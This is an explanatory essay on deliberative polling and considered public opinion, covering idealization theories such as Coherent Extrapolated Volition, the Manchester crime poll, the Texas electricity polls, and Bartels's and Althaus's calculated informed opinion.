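# Deliberative Polling and Considered Public Opinion as a Democratic Form of Idealization

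## Raw opinion, considered opinion and idealized values

A deliberative poll surveys the same random sample of the public twice. The first round, taken when an interviewer first makes contact, records raw opinion, which is what people say in an ordinary survey without preparation. The second records considered opinion, which is what they say after a weekend or so of reading balanced information, discussing it, questioning experts and having time to think. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *What is Deliberative Polling?*, counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin claims that the second round shows what the whole public would think if it had the same chance.

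The claim belongs to a family of ideas, some from philosophy and one from AI research. In each, the views to act on are the ones people would hold under better conditions. Whether anyone needs such views depends on what is wrong with people's raw opinions.

### What an ordinary survey picks up

Most people know little about most policy questions, and in 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible person might not learn more. Suppose a voter has a probability *p* of casting the deciding vote, and the better outcome is worth *B* to her. Studying the issue is then worth at most *p* × *B* to her. If *p* is one in ten million and *B* is ten thousand dollars, that is a tenth of a cent. Downs called this rational ignorance. Because people also follow politics out of duty or enjoyment, the argument does not imply total ignorance, only that most people will not study dull or complicated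 questions.

This ignorance often involves a specific false belief. Fishkin (2006) reports in *Strategies of Public Consultation* that in a national American sample in 2003, only 18 percent knew or guessed that foreign aid takes up one percent or less of the federal budget, and the prevailing view was that foreign aid should be cut. After deliberation, 64 percent had the figure right and a majority wanted to spend more on aid.

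Some survey answers may have no opinion behind them. The classic evidence is in Converse (1964), *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. Philip Converse compared the same Americans' answers to the same questions at two-year intervals. Individuals' answers changed a great deal while the totals barely moved, and answers four years apart correlated about as well as answers two years apart. If people were really changing their minds, the changes should accumulate and the correlation should weaken. A correlation of 0.4 over two years should fall to roughly 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, over four years if opinions keep drifting at the same rate. As Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell recount in *Considered Opinions*, a "black-white" model fitted better, in which a small group gives the same answer every time and a much larger group answers at random. Under that model, the correlation doesn't fall as the interval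 grows. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes.

Other researchers blamed the questions for unstable answers, since a person with a settled view can still answer a vague question inconsistently. Luskin and colleagues consider that dispute more or less over, given how little information most respondents turn out to have. They suspect, though, that "minimal attitudes", with a little thought behind them, are more common than pure guesses. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, however, report in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that researchers agree that policy opinions in surveys are unstable but still disagree about how much of the instability is measurement error. So non-attitudes probably exist, but researchers have not established how common they are.

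Questions about invented issues demonstrate this more directly. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which never existed, and many gave an opinion. Twenty years later The Washington Post asked about repealing it, telling half the sample that President Clinton wanted the repeal and the other half that the Republican Congress did. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010) found that a significant minority in Britain were willing to evaluate policy issues that do not exist. Wording also affects answers to real questions. In 1970s experiments described in Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?*, 44 to 48 percent of Americans opposed allowing speeches by communists, but only about half as many supported forbidding such speeches, although the two positions amount to the same thing.

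Some political scientists think the public's lack of information does little harm. On one account, people use shortcuts, such as which party backs a proposal, to reach the opinions they would hold with full information. On a weaker account, individuals make errors, but these cancel out in the total. Errors cancel out only if they are about equally likely to fall on either side, and the false belief that foreign aid takes up much of the budget pushes everyone who holds it in the same direction.

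Ignorance and non-attitudes need different remedies. If a person's opinion is mistaken, one can ask what she would think without the mistake, but a person with no opinion has to form one, and the result may depend a good deal on how she forms it. Fishkin, writing in Boston Review about his polls on electricity in Texas, acknowledges that many of the final opinions replaced non-attitudes.

### Calculating what people would want

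Idealization means replacing people's actual views with those they would hold under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more reflection. Philosophers have used it largely to say what is good for a person. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Anyone who idealizes has to decide which conditions to improve and by how much. Correcting a mistaken belief about foreign-aid spending is uncontroversial, but adding reflection is less so, because a person who reflects for a year might reach different conclusions depending on what she reads first, and it is hard to say which reading order is right.

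*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes an extreme version of the idea as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow people's stated wishes or a list of values from its programmers. Such idealized wishes are usually called extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's small-scale example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated volition is to get box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

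Yudkowsky knew that the diamond is an easy case, and he named three ways in which an extrapolation can become less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability about where the person would end up. "Muddle" is contradiction within the extrapolated wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create, so that the AI would lean towards leaving things alone. He published a goal and a rough account of its safeguards, but no procedure for computing anyone's volition. Nobody has since produced a complete one, though some researchers now run a far smaller calculation of the same general sort, in which they use language models to simulate citizens deliberating.

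The other way to idealize is to improve the conditions under which some actual people form their opinions, and then ask them what they think. Fishkin compares this with John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy. He argues that if a hypothetical situation has moral weight, one may as well run the experiment and see the result. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, say the advantage is that the behaviour of real participants replaces the theorist's controversial stipulations.

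Deliberative polling idealizes opinion only modestly compared with Yudkowsky's list. Participants know somewhat more and have thought for a weekend longer, in the company of people unlike themselves, but they don't think faster or become the people they wished they were. The advantage is that they remain close to who they were before, and those who have changed their minds are there to explain why.

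### How a deliberative poll works

The organizers interview a random sample of people about the issue before inviting them to an event. This records their raw opinions before the prospect of taking part can influence them, and it lets the organizers compare the people who later attend with those who stay at home.

Organizers then invite people to take part. They cover travel and usually add a fee of 75 to 200 dollars a day, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling* (2009), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods. They have also paid for child care, and in one case they sent a researcher to milk a participant's cows while she was away. A national poll typically gathers 300 to 500 people.

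People who accept the invitation receive a briefing booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. An advisory committee of people with opposing stakes in the issue usually checks the booklet for accuracy and balance. For the deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the committee included the campaigns for and against, and the booklet went through 19 drafts.

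At the event, the organizers randomly assign people to groups of about fifteen. Trained moderators keep their own views to themselves, encourage quiet participants to speak and restrain talkative ones. The groups discuss the proposals and write questions, without trying to reach agreement. They then put the questions to panels of opposing experts and politicians in sessions of the whole sample. Most of these questions concern costs, consequences and trade-offs, on which experts differ, so the panel's balance matters as much as the booklet's.

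Fishkin and Luskin define the deliberation that should happen in these sessions as weighing competing considerations through discussion that is informed (claims are reasonably accurate), balanced (arguments meet counterarguments), conscientious (people talk and listen with civility), substantive (arguments are judged on their merits, whoever makes them) and comprehensive (every view with a significant following gets attention). This standard is purely procedural, so it does not require participants to share premises or to meet a philosopher's standard of good reasoning.

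At the end, all participants confidentially fill in the original questionnaire again. Organizers compare the new distribution of individual answers with the old one, and the group does not issue a collective verdict. Organizers usually report the net change, which is the shift in a percentage or average after individual moves in opposite directions cancel out. The gross change, the share of individuals who moved in any direction, can be much larger.

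Many Deliberative Polls also survey a separate random sample of people who do not take part, asking them the same questions at about the same time. If only the participants' answers change, news events are an unlikely explanation. Luskin and colleagues still call the design a quasi-experiment. Organizers do not take a single pool of willing people and randomly assign some to attend and others not to, and the "treatment" combines everything from the first invitation to the conversations in the hotel bar.

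A Danish poll on adopting the euro, held in 2000, helps separate the effects of different parts of the process, because participants filled in an extra questionnaire on arrival. In the weeks since the first interview, supporters of the euro had learned facts that favoured it and opponents had learned facts that counted against it. By the end of the weekend, each side had also learned the other's facts. Time and motivation alone had made people better informed, but one-sidedly, and the organized part of the process corrected the imbalance. The Danes' voting intentions hardly changed, which Fishkin and Luskin attribute to six earlier referendums on European matters that had left the public comparatively well informed. This suggests that raw and considered opinion on the question were already close.

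### What the second survey can stand for

Fishkin made his case for the method in an Atlantic Monthly article in August 1988 and then in two books. *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991) presents the deliberative poll as prescriptive rather than predictive. *The Voice of the People* (1995) contains the formula that later writers repeat, that an ordinary poll models what the public thinks, given how little it thinks about the matter, while a deliberative poll models what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider it. The first deliberative poll, on crime in Britain, took place in April 1994.

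The Australian referendum shows what the claim does and does not cover. In October 1999, 73 percent of the deliberative sample finished their weekend in favour of the proposed republic. About two weeks later the country voted it down, with around 45 percent in favour. The poll would have been badly wrong as a forecast, but the vote does not refute it as a statement about what Australians would have thought after such a weekend, since hardly any of them had one. That is convenient for the claim's defenders, but it also means that nobody can check the claim directly, so one has to examine the inferences behind it.

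In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, Fishkin (2019) treats this hypothetical inference as both the method's merit and its weak point. He says it requires both good conditions and a sample that represents the public.

With a sample of 300 and evenly split opinion, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/300), or about 5.7 percentage points either way, whether the country has five million people or three hundred million. The real uncertainty is larger for two reasons. First, the formula assumes independent answers, but people who have spent a weekend in the same group of fifteen have influenced one another. If final answers within groups correlated at just 0.05, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7 and the margin to about 7.4 points. Second, not everyone accepts the invitation. In the first British poll, about a third of those interviewed attended. Fishkin and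 Luskin report that attenders are generally slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than the rest. The initial survey can detect such differences. It is less likely to detect whatever makes people willing to give up a weekend to discuss policy with strangers, which might also make them easier to persuade. Repeating the poll with fresh samples helps, and the eight Texas polls offer some reassurance because their results were broadly alike. *Deliberation Day*, which the Center for American Progress published, speaks of "cautious generalizations" to the population, which seems about right.

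The step from one weekend to "good conditions" is a different kind of inference. Fishkin discusses it as a matter of internal validity, the confidence that deliberation and nothing else produced the change. Everett Ladd suspected a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know that someone is studying them (here often with television cameras). In reply, Fishkin and Luskin can point out that the participants who know most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the net change, which looks more like learning than a reaction to being watched. However, keen people may simply both learn more and change their opinions more.

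Even if the weekend did cause the change, no control group can settle whether it provided good conditions. An advisory committee decided which proposals were discussed, and two days may be enough for pensions but too few for nuclear waste. Robert Shapiro complains that the poll can only project what opinion looks like under certain tightly controlled conditions. He is right, but the same is true of any idealization, including Yudkowsky's. The poll's advantage is that its conditions are public, so a critic can read the booklet and say what is missing from it.

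### Juries, assemblies and the trilemma

Deliberative polls are one type of mini-public, the general term for a body of citizens, chosen by lot or so as to resemble the public, that deliberates on a public question. Fishkin sorts methods of consultation by who takes part and by whether they give raw or considered opinion (his own word for the latter is "refined"):

| | Self-selected | Non-random sample | Random sample | Everyone |
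|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw opinion** | Call-in and website polls | Some polls | Most polls | Referendums |
| **Considered opinion** | Discussion groups | Citizens' juries, consensus conferences | Deliberative polls | "Deliberation Day" |

Fishkin's grid favours his own invention, but its distinctions are real. A citizens' jury typically has 12 or 18 members, chosen by quota, who meet for several days or even weeks. A consensus conference begins with volunteers who answer newspaper advertisements. Citizens' assemblies came to prominence with British Columbia's in 2004. They are larger, often 100 people or more, and may meet over many months. Their organizers commonly invite people at random and then choose among those who accept. In Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy*, Fishkin objects that the French climate assembly sent out 350,000 text messages to find 150 people willing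 to spend six months on the subject, and he suspects they were more interested in climate than their neighbours. His own samples have the same problem on a smaller scale, but the first interview lets him measure it.

A deliberative poll also differs from juries and assemblies in that it produces percentages, while they issue recommendations, usually with reasons, that a government can accept or refuse. Poll participants answer in private and need not agree on a text, so they have less reason to conform, and the organizers can see how many of them hold minority views. But the participants don't draft a policy, so someone else must decide what a twenty-point shift in opinion calls for.

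Any mini-public involves only a small fraction of the population, a limitation Fishkin explains through what he calls the trilemma of democratic reform. He wants political equality (equal consideration of everyone's preferences), mass participation and deliberation, but he claims that institutions which secure two of these will routinely undermine the third. Referendums let everyone vote and count the votes equally, but rational ignorance keeps most voters from deliberating. Open public meetings invite everyone to deliberate, but attract an unrepresentative group. Deliberation by a random sample gives each citizen an equal chance of selection, but nearly all of them don't take part.

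This is a claim about incentives and costs, not logical impossibility, so money and effort might in principle overcome the problem. Compulsory voting does not solve it. Australia has had compulsory voting for generations, and it has raised turnout without doing much for voters' knowledge. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which every voter could be paid to attend something like a local deliberative poll. No country has adopted the idea. Until one does, deliberative polling relies on most voters taking seriously the conclusions of the few who took part.

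### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether the absent have any reason to do so is a question of normative legitimacy, which a procedure or decision has if its claim to be followed is justified. Perceived legitimacy depends on whether they in fact accept the outcome as rightful, which surveys can measure. Either kind can easily exist without the other. A government can win wide acceptance for the result of a rigged consultation, and a scrupulous deliberation can have no effect on a public that never heard of it. When Fishkin writes that deliberating citizens "can restore legitimacy to democratic decisions", he could mean either kind, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

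Both senses apply to how Fishkin expects politicians to use the method. In Boston Review he writes that a legislator can do what constituents want, what she thinks is right, or what constituents would want if they were well informed. He finds the third role in Edmund Burke, who, on Fishkin's reading, told the electors of Bristol that they would agree with him if they knew what he knew in London. Fishkin adds that a well-publicized deliberative poll can give legislators "cover to do the right thing". That cover depends on perceived legitimacy, whereas the argument that informed views ought to count for more than uninformed ones is normative, and Burke could make it without consulting his constituents.

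## The first deliberative polls: crime in Britain, electricity in Texas

In the first full deliberative poll, 301 British voters met in Manchester on Friday 15 April 1994 to spend a weekend discussing crime. Channel 4 and The Independent newspaper sponsored the event, and Channel 4 later broadcast two hours of it. Crime, unlike the electricity supply, is a subject most people already have opinions about, and the participants arrived with severe ones.

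### Who came to Manchester

The researchers drew forty parliamentary constituencies at random, then one polling district in each, then names from the electoral register. They interviewed 869 people, 74 percent of those selected. At the end of each interview, they offered the person a weekend at a good hotel, a tour of a television studio and £50. The 301 who came were 35 percent of those interviewed and about 26 percent of those selected.

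The Independent's leading article *Knowledge can change minds* called the participants a microcosm of the population in every significant statistical respect, which was nearly true. Luskin and colleagues compared them with the people who stayed at home and found statistically significant differences on 14 of 102 items, where chance alone would produce about five. The two groups matched closely in age, sex and class, but the participants were somewhat more willing to legalize soft drugs and were better informed. For example, 58 percent of them knew that local magistrates' courts do not hold jury trials, against 47 percent of the others.

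Luskin and colleagues argue that this last difference should make the event look less effective than it was, because well-informed people have less left to learn. Later in the same article, however, they argue that people who already know a lot learn the most, and they find that such people also change their opinions more. In that case, the bias exaggerates the change. Either way, the bias is small, since attenders scored about six percentage points higher on the knowledge questions, and by the article's estimates a gap of that size would account for only about a tenth of the average change in opinion.

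### What changed and what did not

Participants answered 52 questions about crime policy and its factual premises before and after deliberating. The average answer changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of them. In the selection below, 5 means the strongest support for the proposal and 1 the strongest opposition.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Gave a different answer |
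|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% |
| Life sentence for every murderer | 4.33 | 3.99 | 47% |
| Let courts hear that a suspect stayed silent | 3.39 | 2.96 | 60% |
| Keep the right to silence in police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 | 51% |
| Death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |
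| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |

Participants lost some of their faith in prison and became more protective of suspects, but their support for the death penalty and harsher prisons did not change. Luskin and colleagues describe a group that arrived wanting to "hang 'em high" and left still punitive, but somewhat less so.

Opinion also did not simply move to the left. One question asked people to pick the three most effective of six ways to reduce crime. The score for cutting unemployment and poverty fell from 3.10 to 2.35 on a four-point scale, the largest shift in the questionnaire, while the score for moral guidance in schools rose from 1.74 to 2.19. The two changes are not independent, because a person who drops one item from her top three has to add another. After watching the discussions, the researchers thought participants had been struck by the cost of prison,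 by experts who asked them to imagine being wrongly accused, and by stories of poor people who stay honest and comfortable people who steal.

### Net change, gross change and the margin of error

Participants' answers about the death penalty show the difference between net and gross change. The average hardly moved, yet 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time.

Suppose that out of 300 people, 20 percent move towards a policy and 10 percent move away from it. The net change is 10 points and the gross change is 30 percent. To estimate how much of the net change might be due to chance in sampling, we can score each person 1 for a move towards the policy, −1 for a move away and 0 for no move. The average score is 0.10 and the variance is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10², or 0.29. The standard error is therefore √(0.29/300), about 3.1 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval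 runs from roughly 4 to 16 points. Questioning the same people twice gives a more precise estimate than questioning two separate samples of 300. If one sample showed 50 percent support and the other 60, the standard error would be about 4.0 points.

Gross change is harder to interpret. Converse's repeated interviews showed that some people answer inconsistently even when they have learned nothing in between. Their inconsistent answers inflate gross change but largely cancel out in the net figure. Luskin and colleagues count high gross change as a success for the method, but they had no comparison group of people who answered twice without attending, so some unknown part of that 42 percent could be ordinary inconsistency.

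The interval of 4 to 16 points also depends on the assumption that the people who declined the invitation would have reacted as the attenders did. If the 65 percent who stayed away would not have changed their opinions even after the same weekend, a 10-point change among attenders would correspond to a 3.5-point change in the population. A correlation of 0.05 between opinion changes within the same discussion group would widen the interval to about 2 to 18 points.

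The researchers cannot make a similar correction for the choice of briefing materials and speakers. All 301 people received the same booklet and questioned the same panels, so the Manchester poll tested only one set of materials and speakers. Inviting a thousand people would not have shown what a different booklet would have done.

### Whether the people who learned most changed most

Fishkin's argument requires that opinions change because people have learned and thought about the issue. To test this, Luskin and colleagues gave participants eight true-or-false statements before and after the poll, four about the legal system and four about British politics in general. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined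 rose from 20 to 58 percent. Knowledge about jury trials rose by ten points. The share who knew whether British courts could still sentence a murderer to death fell from 85 to 80 percent. General political knowledge did not change significantly.

The two facts that spread most both weigh against the view that Britain imprisons too few people. They were true, but at another weekend participants could have learned equally true facts that supported that view. "Learning" here therefore partly means picking up the particular facts that this event conveyed.

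The obvious way to link knowledge to opinion would be to compare each person's gain in score with her change of view. Luskin and colleagues rejected it because somebody who gets everything right at the start cannot improve her score, however much she learns. They used the final score instead, on the theory that people who know a lot at the end have usually learned a lot. After dropping a confusing question about the electoral register, they combined the policy questions into five areas, put each on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated:

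change in opinion = *a* + *b* × final knowledge score + *c* × initial distance from one's group

In four areas (punishment, policing, suspects' rights and self-protection), better-informed people moved further in the direction the whole sample was moving. The difference in movement between answering every question correctly and answering none correctly was about 7 to 10 percent of the scale. On policing, the equation implies almost no change for someone who got everything wrong and a change of a tenth of the scale for someone who got everything right. In the fifth area (family, television and school discipline), knowledge made no difference.

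This is decent evidence that the change did not come mostly from confused people deferring to confident speakers, but weaker evidence that learning caused it. According to a footnote, the score from the *first* interview gives essentially the same results, and the paper uses the final score for "theoretical/rhetorical reasons". The data are therefore equally consistent with the people who moved furthest having been well informed before they were invited.

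Participants might also have conformed to their groups. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had collected evidence that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes. Manchester had twenty groups and five policy areas, making 100 cases in which to look for this effect. The group moved further from the sample's initial average in 51 cases, and opinions within the group converged in 53, roughly as expected if there were no general tendency in either direction. A group's initial position did shift its members' views slightly, by about 4 percent of the scale between the least and most favourable groups. These figures cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of information, but a later experiment in New Haven did.

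### The National Issues Convention

Because the poll had no comparison group, news about crime might have changed everyone's opinions, including those of people who stayed at home. Luskin and colleagues thought this implausible because they knew of nothing obvious in the media that could have done it. The first American deliberative poll offered a better way to check for such outside influences.

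The National Issues Convention was a four-day meeting in Austin, Texas, in January 1996. Its 459 delegates discussed the economy, the family and America's role in the world. The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer's *National Issues Convention, 1996* (1996) shows them questioning Senator Richard Lugar in person and three other Republican presidential candidates by satellite, and then Vice President Al Gore, for the Democrats, the next day. According to Participedia's *1996 United States National Issues Convention Deliberative Poll* (2016), the event cost about 3.5 million dollars, half of the people interviewed attended, and the overall response rate was 36 percent.

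The Christian Science Monitor's report from Austin, *New Poll Shows Power Of a Little Information*, noted that some delegates had changed their minds even on the flat tax, a single rate of income tax. Pew Research Center was less impressed. Support for the flat tax fell, opposition to easier divorce grew and delegates became more tolerant of foreign aid, but Pew judged that the stability of other attitudes "dwarfed" these few significant changes. The two assessments are compatible because a poll can show many statistically significant changes but few large ones. With 459 people answering twice, and about 30 percent of them changing sides, a net shift of only five points is significant.

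The survey researchers Warren Mitofsky and Daniel Merkle objected to the convention's attendance, artificial conditions and lack of a proper comparison group. On attendance, Fishkin and Luskin reply that commercial polls also miss most of the people they try to reach and learn almost nothing about them, whereas the organizers of a deliberative poll have already interviewed the people who don't attend. Those interviews can show whether attendees and absentees started with different opinions, but not whether attendees are easier to persuade. The political scientist Arthur Lupia raised the same issue about a European poll in 2007. In *The problems of deliberative polls*, he asked the organizers either to base their claims on evidence about who accepts and who refuses, or to scale the claims back and publish the recruitment figures, a second option that would be easy for them to take.

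The complaint about artificial conditions is much the same as Robert Shapiro's, and defenders answer that unusual conditions are the point of the exercise. That answer justifies the extra information and discussion, but not the side effects of being a guest. Pew found that the share of delegates who believed officials cared what they thought rose from 41 to 60 percent, which it considered unsurprising because the organizers had flown them in from all over the country.

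Some of what looks like a change of opinion may be a change in how participants read the questionnaire. Bradburn (1998) starts from a model in which survey respondents must first work out what a question means, and people may understand the same words differently after days of discussing the subject.

The convention had better comparison groups than its critics acknowledged. The organizers telephoned a fresh random sample at about the time the event ended, as well as a random half of the people who had taken the first interview but not attended. Luskin and colleagues report that most of the significant changes among delegates remained after they subtracted the changes in either group. Outside news is therefore unlikely to explain those changes, though self-selection may.

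### Electricity in Texas

The next polls were about electricity in Texas, a subject on which hardly anyone had a settled view. One of Converse's original examples of a non-attitude came from a question on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Texas electricity companies were regional monopolies, and the state's Public Utility Commission required them to file plans for meeting future demand that took customers' preferences into account. Public meetings were no help in learning those preferences, because they attracted mainly people with a financial stake. Between May 1996 and October 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls instead.

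Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) report on all eight Texas polls in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*. Only 16 to 23 percent of those interviewed attended, or about 8 percent of the people the pollsters had originally tried to reach. The researchers concede that spending a weekend on electricity "is not everybody's idea of fun". Attenders and absentees gave similar answers on policy, differing significantly on 6 percent of the questions, about what chance would produce. They differed more in knowledge, and much more in their willingness to join the companies' own energy programmes.

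The first three polls served companies in the Central and South West group, which was considering four ways to meet future demand: build fossil-fuel plants, buy power from elsewhere, build renewable plants, or reduce demand by using electricity more efficiently. One of the three companies, Central Power and Light, expected to need another 200 to 400 megawatts between 1999 and 2001, according to *Educated Opinions*, an account of these polls.

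Across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay something extra for things like wind and solar power rose from 52 to 84 percent. (The book extract in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Cheap and Clean* reports that most people were unwilling to pay at first, which conflicts with the 52 percent.) Many offered very little. Luskin and colleagues suspect that participants had learned how cheap the policy was, since a couple of dollars a month from each customer can finance a good deal of wind power. Participants were also only answering a questionnaire, and may have been less willing to pay an actual bill.

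At the same time, renewable energy lost its place as the first choice in two of the three early polls. Before deliberating, customers in all three gave renewable plants the highest average priority of the four options. Afterwards, customers of Central Power and Light put efficiency first and fossil-fuel plants second, while customers of Southwestern Electric Power put efficiency first and renewables second. Only customers of West Texas Utilities kept renewables at the top. Support for building fossil-fuel plants rose in all three polls. Fewer participants than before wanted renewables to come first, although more wanted them somewhere in the mix.

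Luskin and colleagues attribute this to realism, because participants learned that large-scale renewable power was still expensive and might be unreliable. Their statistics give that explanation little support. When they repeated the Manchester test, participants with higher final knowledge scores were no more likely than others to have become less supportive of renewables, and they moved less towards fossil fuels than the others did. Knowledge had the expected relationship with opinion change on three of the six topics tested (importing power, competition and mixing energy sources), no significant relationship on two, and the opposite relationship on fossil fuels.

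The series is more useful for addressing the worry that the Manchester results came from a single event. The eight polls had different participants, moderators and schedules. Of the 231 experts who appeared on panels, 141 appeared only once and none attended all eight polls. Across the three polls with nearly identical questionnaires, no question showed significant changes in opposite directions. One eloquent speaker or unusual sample cannot easily explain results that recur so regularly.

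Getting the same result in several polls does not rule out a bias they all share, and the results on electricity deregulation show how this could matter. In each of the first three polls, support for competition between suppliers fell, by as much as a fifth of the scale, although the booklets and panels had barely touched on the subject. By the time of the other five, deregulation was a live political issue, and the organizers covered it directly. Once participants discussed the question properly, support rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by insignificant amounts. The new briefing may not be the whole explanation, because public debate had also changed in the meantime.

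### From the polls to the wind farms

Texas later became the country's leading wind-power state, and the organizers soon claimed some credit. UT News' *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (February 1998) announced that the first three polls had led to unprecedented investment in renewable energy and conservation. Luskin and colleagues wrote the following year that the companies had invested in West Texas wind "directly and consciously" because of the results. Both claims come from interested parties, since UT News is the University of Texas's news service and Fishkin and Luskin ran the university centre that collected fees for using the Deliberative Polling trademark.

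More independent support comes from *Listening to Customers*, a report by NREL, the US government's renewable-energy laboratory. Its subtitle credits the polls with helping to build 1,000 megawatts of new projects. NREL adds that neither the companies nor the regulators had anticipated the results, and that both changed course. The best evidence about how this happened concerns Pat Wood, who chaired the Public Utility Commission. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) describes the polls as the source of his "renewable-energy epiphany". Companies that need a regulator's approval have reason to pay attention to his views, so a change in Wood's thinking could have affected investment even if no executive cared what the participants thought.

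Other causes also contributed, and some came first. The Texas Tribune also reports that in the spring of 1996, around the time of the first poll, the state's renewable-energy association was already praising Governor George W. Bush for telling his officials to pay attention to renewables. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* mentions better technology, cheaper equipment, and ranchers and oil producers who saw a chance to profit from wind. In 1999 the legislature opened the electricity market to competition, which ended the series of polls. The same law required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009.

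The polls probably influenced Wood, and through him the companies' plans. But crediting the polls with a particular number of megawatts would require knowing how much wind power Texas would have built without them. With a sympathetic governor, falling costs and a legal mandate, it would surely have built a good deal.

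## Calculating informed opinion from survey data

In February 1996, a month after the National Issues Convention, the political scientist Larry Bartels published *Uninformed votes* (1996), which used only ordinary election surveys to estimate how a better informed American electorate would have voted. For each voter who knew little about politics, Bartels worked out how well-informed people with similar demographics voted, and used that to predict how she would have voted with their knowledge.

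Bartels was arguing against the view that voters manage well enough with shortcuts. The political scientist Samuel Popkin had suggested that familiarity with a community's culture is an easy test of whether a candidate can relate to its problems. President Gerald Ford failed that test when he bit into a tamale without removing the husk. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels asks whether Mexican American voters would have been right to infer that Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan. He writes that neither he nor Popkin has any idea. To find out how well shortcuts work in general, he compared voters' actual choices with the choices he calculated they would have made if informed.

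### From a survey to an informed public

The calculation needs a survey that records people's opinions, their demographic characteristics and how much they know about politics. Bartels measured knowledge by the interviewer's rating of each respondent. Scott Althaus, who applied the method to policy questions in 1998, used a quiz that asked, for example, who holds a particular office and which party controls Congress. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) cites evidence that as few as five such questions produce scores that correlate with interviewers' ratings.

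The analyst then fits an equation to the survey. If *K* runs from 0 for an uninformed person to 1 for a fully informed one, Bartels's version is in essence:

probability of support = Φ[*K* × (*a* + *b* × group) + (1 − *K*) × (*c* + *d* × group)]

"Group" stands for all the demographic characteristics, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The first bracket applies to informed people and the second to uninformed people, with everyone else somewhere in between. After fitting the equation to the data, the analyst sets *K* to 1 for everybody, keeps their demographic characteristics the same, and averages the resulting probabilities.

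Because the two brackets have separate coefficients, knowledge can push different groups in opposite directions. Suppose the public consists of two groups:

| | Share of the public | Share informed | Support among the informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Group B** | 40% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Overall support is 56 percent in group A (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60) and 60 percent in group B. Weighting these by group size gives 57.6 percent, which is what an ordinary poll would report. To calculate informed support, one assumes that everyone in each group would think like that group's informed members. The result is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70, or 52 percent.

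The fall of 5.6 points is the net result of two opposing changes. The uninformed members of group A, who make up 48 percent of the public, each become 20 points less likely to support the policy, which lowers total support by 9.6 points. The uninformed members of group B, who make up 20 percent, each become 20 points more likely to support it, which adds 4 points. Ignoring direction, the average individual change across the whole public is 13.6 points.

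A simpler approach is to count only the people who are already informed. Some pollsters have done roughly this by asking questions hard enough to make ill-informed respondents answer "don't know" and then leaving those respondents out. In the example, this approach gives 58.75 percent, which is further from the calculated figure than raw opinion was. Group B makes up 40 percent of the public but 20 of every 32 informed people, so its views count for too much. Anyone relying on this figure would conclude that information slightly raises support for the policy, when on the example's assumptions information would lower support. Althaus objects to such filters because the people they remove come mainly from certain demographic groups, whose needs and values the remaining respondents may not share.

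An equation that gave knowledge the same effect in both groups would also fail. In a simple linear version fitted to these figures, the two groups' opposite effects would almost cancel out, and the estimate of informed support would be about 57.9 percent.

### What Bartels and Althaus found

Bartels studied the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the probability calculated for that person if fully informed. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, which changes the winning margin in a two-candidate race by almost ten points. Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Shortcuts had not made up for voters' ignorance. In his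 later account, Bartels put voters' actual choices about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses.

Althaus found a similar pattern in opinions on policy. According to figures that Ahlstrom-Vij takes from Althaus's 2003 book, reported and calculated opinion differed by an average of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The difference for the public as a whole was often enough to change which answer had the most support, and on questions about governance it did so nearly half the time.

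The calculated public was more dovish but also more interventionist in foreign policy than the real one, and less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues. It was more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. The changes were larger for poor people, rural people and those who had dropped out of high school than for affluent people, city dwellers and graduates. On political equality, Althaus concludes from such differences that a survey can count everyone's answers equally and still misrepresent what less informed groups would want if they knew as much as the rest.

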